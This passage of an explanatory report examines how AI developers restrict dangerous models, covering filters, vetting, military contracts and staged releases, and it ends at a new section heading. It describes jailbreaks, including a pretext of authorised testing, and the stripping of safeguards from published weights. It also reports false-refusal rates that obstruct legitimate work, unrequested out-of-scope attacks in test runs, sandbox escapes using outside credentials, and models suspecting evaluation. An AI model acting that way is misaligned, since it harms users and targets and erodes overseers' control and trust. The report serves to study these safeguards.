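A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can obstruct a public health agency, and the model can distinguish the two only if someone configures it to. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met such refusals in 2025, and government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in litigation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the agency's use of commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version Anthropic builds for national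 security customers. The court found no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's solution. Still, the issue was only "almost resolved" according to an email in the record, so the agency evidently waited some time for a full fix.

### Filters and monitoring

Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes filters, also called classifiers, as small models that check what a large model does and can block some of it. The large model's host usually runs these filters. Monitoring is broader because it can also record activity and look for patterns across many conversations that each seem harmless.

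Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude's trained refusals alone and 4.4% of the time once filters were added. The filters also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added much less computing.

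A developer's tests of its own product are not independent, and machine-written attacks may be weaker than human ones. When Anthropic invited the public to try to break the restrictions on a demonstration system in February 2025, 339 people took part and four got through all eight levels. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, in every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). But the effort required had risen sharply. For biological misuse, its testers needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

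An attack success rate of 4.4% protects the developer only if attackers get few attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be 1 − 0.956^*n*. This chance is about 13% after three tries and passes 50% on the sixteenth. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may do better. A developer that closes an account after a few blocked attempts therefore gets much more protection from the same filter than one that lets the user keep trying.

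Automatically closing the account behind every request a filter blocks would punish many innocent users. Suppose one request in 100,000 is forbidden. Out of a million requests, ten would be forbidden, and the filter would catch nine or ten of them. If it also blocked 0.38% of the harmless requests, it would stop about 3,800 of those, so only about one blocked request in 400 would be forbidden. If it blocked 0.05% of the harmless requests and caught just as many forbidden ones, about one blocked request in 53 would be forbidden. The developer still needs people, or a slower and more careful model, to review the blocked requests.

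An average false-refusal rate also hides differences between users. A filter may never block a hospital's billing office but may block its poisons unit every day, because the unit's ordinary questions resemble the prohibited ones. A developer that wants to know whether its filters are tolerable should measure false refusals separately for the professions whose work is closest to the restricted subjects.

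### Vetting and withdrawal of access

Vetting lets a developer relax its filters for the poisons unit without relaxing them for everyone. The developer, or a partner that resells the model, checks who the customer is and what it does. Toh and Jain propose stricter checks for more capable models. Anyone could use a modest teaching model anonymously, users of stronger research models would register and have their use recorded, and only vetted organisations would get frontier systems, with identity checks and full logs. Developers have relied on vetting most heavily for models with strong cyber abilities.

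Vetting takes up legitimate users' time and intrudes on their privacy, and it tends to favour large institutions over independent researchers who cannot easily prove their purpose. It also establishes who someone is more reliably than it predicts what they will do. An approved toxicologist can misuse the model, have a password stolen, or move to a new employer with different aims.

As a last resort, the developer can withdraw access by suspending an account or ending a contract. Its effectiveness is limited by how well the developer detects violations. A mistaken or overly broad suspension may hurt many people who did nothing wrong. If one doctor breaks the rules and the developer cuts off the whole hospital, every ward loses its AI-generated summaries. A banned user may also open another account or switch to a competitor's model.

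An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 involved most of these methods. Anthropic said a group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a few important decisions.

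Anthropic's usage policy forbade using Claude to break into organisations' systems, and the company had trained Claude to refuse such requests. The attackers pretended to be a security firm running authorised tests and split the work into tasks that looked innocent individually. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned the accounts it identified, and notified affected organisations. The bans stopped the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

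The case is good evidence that monitoring can find abuse that a model misses when it evaluates requests one at a time. It provides little evidence of how often monitoring succeeds, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected. Anthropic could also respond this way only because the attackers used a model on infrastructure where the company could see their activity and close their accounts.

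### Who runs the computers?

If the model runs on the developer's computers and the hospital uses it over the internet, the developer can use every method described so far. The hospital, however, has to send patient records to another company and depend on it for continued service.

Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025, shows how little control a supplier can have over a model after delivering it to a known customer. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. The deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these technical facts in August 2026, and neither side disputed them.

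Claude Gov keeps some of the protections in commercial Claude, including its training to follow human intentions. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which assigns each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was shorter than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technologically.

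The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model to find out whether it suits their purposes. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and only responds to feedback and requests. Anthropic cannot use the results to determine whether these customers follow the usage policy.

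A military customer has good reason to want this arrangement, since it would be reckless to depend in battle on a model that a supplier could switch off. Anthropic's lack of access also helped it in the district court by undercutting the Pentagon's claim that the company could sabotage a deployed model. But this isolation also prevents the supplier from noticing a breach. And if someone finds a jailbreak for a static copy of the model, the jailbreak keeps working until the customer installs a replacement.

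Developers have even less control once they publish a model's weights. Anyone can download the model, and Toh and Jain point out that users can then remove its safeguards without the developer's help or knowledge. They cite one team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing, and another that got a similar result with about a hundred training examples. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures may not hold for current models, but a user who has the weights can still retrain them. Toh and Jain add that a buyer can learn little about modified versions from safety tests of the original.

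Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through a service that lets customers train their own variant. The developer can detect such attempts and revoke access.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that publishing a model has benefits. The hospital could keep patient records on its own machines, and independent researchers could examine the model. Those benefits interest the Pentagon too. Its May 2026 agreements included Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which a buyer can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A buyer who can modify a model can also train it to stop refusing requests the buyer wants fulfilled.

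| Method | Developer hosts the model | Claude Gov | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Developer can check them against its logs | Anthropic depends on the customer's word | A licence, often with users the developer cannot identify |
| Trained refusals | Developer can revise them in a new model | Fixed until the customer installs a new model | Users can remove them |
| Filters and monitoring | Developer runs and updates them | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and no blocking | Only what the user chooses to install |
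| Vetting | Developer or reseller checks customers | Anthropic knows the institution but cannot see who sends a prompt | None for later copies |
| Withdrawal | Within minutes | No remote shutdown | Impossible for existing copies |

Which of these columns applies depends on whether the developer operates the filters, sees the results and can stop the service. Knowing that a system runs in the cloud is not enough to tell, because Claude Gov also runs on cloud companies' platforms.

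### What OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

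The published text allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where law, regulations or Pentagon policy require human control. It likewise bars the system from making other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same authorities. Intelligence work must comply with listed laws and directives, and may not include "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

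OpenAI relies less on these clauses than on what it calls its safety stack, the technical safeguards it runs around the model. It says that it keeps full discretion over the stack and will not supply models without safety training. It also says that it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearance are to help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also to be involved. If this works as described, OpenAI has far more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But OpenAI was describing a plan. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, noted that spring that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for use on classified networks.

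Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the protections were likely to be ineffective at best. Its main objection was about data the government buys. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. If that practice is lawful, a contract that permits lawful uses does not obviously stop a model from analysing the data. The word "unconstrained" adds little protection, because almost any constraint would satisfy it.

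OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement on 2 March. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban explicitly covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal information, which answers much of Transformer's objection. The Pentagon could still argue that it did not intend to include Americans in an analysis of a large dataset, and the clause's opening ties the ban to "applicable laws".

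According to OpenAI, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) observed that outsiders could not tell whether the contract makes this binding, because OpenAI had not released it. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told a critic that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

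The published clauses only partly support OpenAI's claim that later changes to surveillance and weapons laws would not loosen the contract's limits. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws as they exist today, but the clauses give a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They also cite named statutes, an executive order and "applicable" directives, which a lawyer could read as including later amendments. The complete contract may settle the point.

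OpenAI also says that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it will not install them on edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. This would keep a weapon that has lost its communications from using the model. However, a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a working link. To prevent that, OpenAI would need its filters or staff to detect this use.

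The largest uncertainty is what happens when a filter blocks a lawful use. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, asks whether the company's discretion over its safeguards or the customer's right to all lawful uses would then take precedence. She says the answer depends on unpublished contract language. Transformer adds that the Pentagon could probably jailbreak the safeguards anyway, citing the AI Security Institute's finding. It would be strange for the Pentagon to routinely attack its own supplier's filters, but an individual unit might try.

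Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon released the document in response to a freedom of information lawsuit that had requested only final contracts, and a separate paper signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of it. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is right, the request shows that the Pentagon considered trained refusals negotiable.

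In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security work and applied them to its existing Pentagon contract. It said the contract barred using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated this in late November. That summary is broader than the published clause, which bars this use only where law or policy already requires human control.

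### What Google and xAI agreed

Google's agreement followed in late April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a source confirmed the agreement allows "all lawful use". Other outlets relay the remaining terms from The Information, a technology news site. PYMNTS quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the oversight condition could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the clause would permit mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight and control. Google's public statement, which 9to5Google reproduces, has the same ambiguity.

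Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and accepted that it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If both accounts are accurate, this differs considerably from OpenAI's arrangement. OpenAI says it decides what its filters block, whereas Google's filters would enforce a limit only as long as the government wanted them to.

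Less is known about xAI, the Grok developer owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that SpaceX and OpenAI had both agreed to any lawful military use before the Pentagon announced its wider set of deals on 1 May. Fortune (2026) describes xAI's terms as similar to Google's. By 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026).

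Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports, citing an anonymous source, that one company in the May announcement secured a clause requiring human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The source did not name the company, so the clause cannot be attributed to any of the three.

| Company | Public terms for classified use | Terms known only from reporting |
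|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excerpts that the company chose, including the March amendment, and one heavily redacted contract document | Whether the signed contract ever sought "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI denies |
| Google | A general statement on surveillance and weapons | All lawful uses; filters adjusted on request; no veto |
| xAI | No published wording | Any lawful use |

Outsiders may wait a long time to see the rest of the contracts. Poulson explains that the Pentagon often buys AI through Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules and do not appear on the government's public spending website. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the four developers' contracts. By September, the only contract for classified networks it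 had produced was OpenAI's.

### Is an unobservable restriction only a promise?

A sceptic could say that Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were never useful restrictions, because the company could not detect a breach, prevent one or switch off the model afterwards. On this view, the limits were only a promise by the Pentagon that Anthropic chose to trust.

That is correct as a description of the technology, but a contractual promise creates a duty that people inside the customer's organisation can cite. A military lawyer can cite it when advising against an operation, and an officer can cite it when objecting to an order. If a breach becomes known through a leak, an inspection or a court case, the clause also gives the developer grounds to end the contract, as OpenAI says it could.

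Written terms also leave a record of what the parties agreed. When the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could check the claim against the policy and the emails. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any such restriction beyond the usage policies.

The behaviour of both parties is further evidence against the sceptic. The Pentagon worked hard to remove two clauses that Anthropic could not enforce, and Anthropic gave up a large customer to keep them. Symbolism and politics may explain part of this, but an organisation that planned to ignore a clause in secret would have found it easier to sign it than to fight it.

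A contractual duty deters violations less when they are unlikely to be discovered, and secrecy makes discovery unlikely in the military uses that worry people most. Ending a contract is also slow when the customer holds the model. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but allowed the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out, even though the government itself wanted to stop using them.

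A contract can narrow the enforcement gap without letting the supplier shut the system off or read secret prompts. Claude Gov already assigns risk scores to prompts. The parties could agree to keep those scores and let an inspector with a security clearance, independent of both the supplier and the operational units, sample the highest-scoring prompts. The inspector would need to report only whether the customer had kept to the terms. Neither OpenAI's published clauses nor the reported terms of Google's agreement provide for such an inspector.

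## How have developers released models with dangerous cyber and biological capabilities?

A hospital's records software almost certainly contains undiscovered security flaws. A model that can find them would help the hospital's IT staff fix them, but it would also help a ransomware gang break in. A developer may therefore withhold the model even though it does this task well, because the safeguards that should stop the gang from using it may not be ready, or because the hospital may need time to repair its software before attackers get the same tool.

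In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used two approaches to releasing models with dangerous capabilities, sometimes for the same model. One was to strengthen their own safeguards and then release the model to everyone. The other was to give defenders access before attackers, which was necessary because a developer cannot repair other people's software.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it described the staged release as a test case for developers of more powerful models.

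The test was inconclusive. Misuse may have been rare because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Two other researchers also published a replica of the full-sized model in August, so for the last three months OpenAI was withholding a model whose replica was already public. OpenAI couldn't reverse any stage of the release, because it published the weights. By 2026 developers hosted their strongest models, which let them release a model to some customers before others and withdraw it if something went wrong.

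### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic decided against general release. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, on terms that restrict its use to cyber security. ITPro names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among the first partners. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

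Anthropic thus withheld the model from the public and restricted how partners could use it. A partner could use the model to scan its own code for flaws but not to draft its annual report, although the model would have done that well too.

Anthropic stated in the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it judged the catastrophic risks that the policy covers to be low. Readers could not have used the policy to predict this decision, the best-known case of withholding a model in 2026, and they cannot use it to predict the next one.

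The UK's AI Security Institute provided some outside evidence of the danger by testing Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and in later tests it completed six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model really improved, since a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the true success rate had not changed.

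Even the lower success rate, three in ten, is worrying because an attacker can keep trying. Five independent attempts at that rate give an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Staff defending a real network may notice the first attempt and respond, so an attacker's odds could be considerably worse outside a simulation.

Anthropic also said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", as Willison quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. It planned to try them on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. Willison, who had no access to the model because he was not a partner, thought the risks were credible and the extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic's condition did not include a standard for how well the safeguards had to work.

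### One model, two products

Two months later, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has filters for cyber security, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Mythos 5 came with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic planned a separate programme to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers.

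When a filter detects one of these subjects, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The hospital's IT staff, who wanted to scan the records software, would have got Opus almost every time, though an employee in the billing office might never notice a switch.

Anthropic describes requests as ranging from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, and it deliberately set the filters to block many that are probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters usually unlocks something like routine debugging and leaves the dangerous abilities out of reach. The margin was wider than in any earlier launch, so more legitimate users lost access to the stronger model.

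The evidence for readiness came mostly from failed attacks. Outside participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic wrote that unbreakable filters are probably impossible for any model. It aimed to make attacks so slow and expensive that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. To do this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, which is a serious concern for a hospital that sends patient records.

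### Who suspended Fable 5?

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its powers over exports, in what the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the first known use of its kind.

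The government's order restricted who could use the two models, but it did not cover Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the order gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

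Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the Amazon researchers had got past a filter without reaching any ability unique to Fable. Anthropic had the most to lose, but its account is specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict.

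On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless coding work. The settlement does not show who was right about the danger, since officials may have seen the new filter as necessary or as a convenient way to end the dispute.

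Anthropic and the government had applied different standards. Anthropic thought a model was ready for release if nobody could find a broad, easy way past its safeguards. The government recalled Anthropic's model over a weakness that Anthropic called narrow. Anthropic argued that all existing safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so the government's standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

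Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. It would score how much ability an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could learn the technique. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero for ability gained but might score high for ease, since the prompt was simple. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the scores, so it would not yet have settled the argument.

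### How Anthropic loosened the limits

Anthropic relaxed Fable's filters over the following months. On 7 August it cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by letting Fable answer everyday health and educational questions, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.1 in September, it let the public use the model to search for software flaws but not to write exploits for them. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November.

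| Version | Security work that goes to an Opus model | Biology that goes to an Opus model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Nearly all security work, including finding flaws | Most biology and chemistry |
| Fable 5.1, September | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, scanning compiled programs | Research and development in the life sciences |
| Fable 5.2, November | High-risk tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits | Most biology research |

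Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cyber interventions per session fell by about 60% for users of its programming tool. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about a further 60% with Fable 5.2, and biology blocks by about 40%. Together, the two cyber figures would mean about 84% fewer interruptions than before September, although Anthropic measured them on different sets of products.

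Filters may block fewer requests because they are more accurate or because they are more permissive. Part of the September improvement came from allowing a task that Anthropic had previously forbidden. Anthropic's own assessment is that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but those tests would not show how well the filters around it work.

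The full model still goes only to vetted organisations. They apply through the cyber and life sciences programmes, which Anthropic expanded in the autumn. Companies with an enterprise contract don't need vetting to use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and tracks whether they have fixed the flaws it finds. The hospital's software supplier could get much of the defensive benefit this way without having an unrestricted model to misuse.

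### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, the highest in its framework. It confirmed the classification on 1 September, the first such classification for any OpenAI model, and began releasing the model on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI gives more cyber access to customers it has vetted through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals.

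Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require this, while OpenAI later released a model it had placed in its most dangerous category. OpenAI bases release on the risk that remains after safeguards, so the two decisions are less inconsistent than they look. Still, customers cannot tell from a model's danger rating whether they will be able to buy it.

On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help write fixes. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The model went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive testing. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were early users, and requests must come from approved networks by default, according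 to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

Vetting customers does not stop a model from attacking targets outside its permitted scope on its own. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that it had tested for this in a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by compromising software it depends on. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did this in 6.3% of runs.

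Astra harmed no real system because the institute had simulated everything. The 29.2% figure applies only to the scenarios the institute chose, so it does not estimate how often ordinary sessions would end in an attack. The test also does not show how often the filters in the released product would have stopped the model. It is more relevant to the risk with customers who have permission to work with fewer filters.

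Later models did better in their developers' own tests. When the prompt contained no special safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber exceeded its permitted scope in 5.51% of graded runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in only 0.07%. These figures are from a different test, so they aren't comparable with the institute's 29.2%. OpenAI had also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation modelled on the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. A good score on a similar exercise is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

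Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Help Net Security notes that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real work.

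### Biological thresholds

OpenAI made its first precautionary judgement about biology in July 2025, more than a year before Astra. It released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools, and treated it as High for biological and chemical risk. High means a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway, including trained refusals, always-on filters, and account monitoring. The Critical level applies to models that could help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

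Anthropic similarly distinguishes between known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). For CB-1, it relies on filters that block a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and it protects the model's weights against theft. In April, it judged that with these measures the risk from Mythos Preview was "very low but not negligible". For CB-2, it thought the risk would remain low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

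Older versions of Anthropic's policy matched each threshold to a set of safeguards. Since February 2026, the company still has to address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but its overall assessment of the risk counts for more. In June, for example, Anthropic judged that the model underlying Fable 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It still extended its filters from a narrow set of weapons questions to most of biology and chemistry. It made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 in September and kept research biology restricted.

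One of the experiments behind the June decision used adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics so that the answers could not be in the training data. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. The task was a simple one on a medical virus, and shell assembly is the easiest trait to predict in this context. The experiment shows that a general model has learned a skill useful for both medicine and weapons, but it does not show that anyone could make a weapon with it.

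OpenAI assigned the higher rating because it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic was also uncertain, but it kept the lower rating and added safeguards. Users experience much the same thing either way, but it is easier for outsiders to hold OpenAI accountable because its rating commits it to safeguards, while Anthropic can remove its extra filters without changing its rating.

Early access for defenders also does less good in biology. A software company can often repair a known flaw within weeks, but researchers who learn that a new pathogen is possible cannot protect the population that fast. Safeguards against biological misuse therefore have to hold for much longer, and Anthropic has reason to loosen them more slowly than its cyber safeguards. Keeping them strict, however, can deny biology companies and hospitals the accurate answers they need.

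### What a few months' delay can buy

The best evidence that early access helps comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that over a year of work with successive Claude models, each round left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 flaws that Mozilla rated high severity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Defenders evidently gain from early access to each new model, but their software is never ready for all later ones.

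Flaws must also be fixed, and the fixes installed, before users are protected. By early November Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, according to Help Net Security, and The Vanguard USA relays a claim that the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported. Even if every flaw had a fix, a hospital that installs updates twice a year would remain vulnerable until its next update. It might be at greater risk in the meantime, because attackers can study a published fix to learn where the flaw was.

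The hospital was not a Glasswing partner, and the small company that makes its records software probably wasn't either. Anthropic chose partners that maintain important software infrastructure, but far more organisations must meet that criterion than it admitted, so it had to choose among them. Amazon and Microsoft were obvious choices because so much software runs on their systems. They also sell access to Claude, and a rival or a poor hospital could fairly ask whether that helped them get in. Access also depended on nationality. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

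Some excluded defenders argue that the restrictions help attackers. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, security researchers complained that limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Vetting users stops an attacker only while the restricted model can do something the attacker's own model cannot.

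That advantage may last only months. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. At that rate, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview on such tasks between August and November 2026, counting from April. The estimate is an average across test tasks, and a given ability may spread faster or slower. Running large open models also takes money and skill, so a hosted model with filters will still deter some amateurs after open models catch up.

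A delay of four to seven months is still useful to Mozilla, which can repair a browser and send the update to its users in that time. It is much less useful to an organisation that gets access in the sixth month. The case for delay therefore depends on how quickly developers give defenders access or do the defensive work for them. OpenAI is scanning some open-source software without charge and has announced a $1 billion programme to support defenders of essential services. Its search of the Linux kernel reportedly cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential issues, or about $1,300 each. A large company can easily pay that, unlike volunteers who maintain a small program.

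The lag also suggests when a restriction should end. If an independent tester finds that a downloadable model matches Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, attackers have that ability whatever Anthropic does, and withholding it from an unvetted hospital does little to protect anyone. Anthropic opened this ability to the public in September, within the range implied by the institute's estimate, though the reason it gave was the value of defensive work. Developers could plan for such a review by naming in advance the ability they are restricting and the tester whose results would prompt it.

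## Are language models reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons?

Anthropic said it excluded fully autonomous weapons because its models would do the work badly. The main reason developers restrict cyber and biology models, by contrast, is that they are good at dangerous work. Anthropic's reason is a judgement about readiness, so evidence could confirm or overturn it. That evidence is easy to misread because "autonomous weapon" has several meanings and a weapon can be autonomous without containing a language model.

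### What makes a weapon autonomous?

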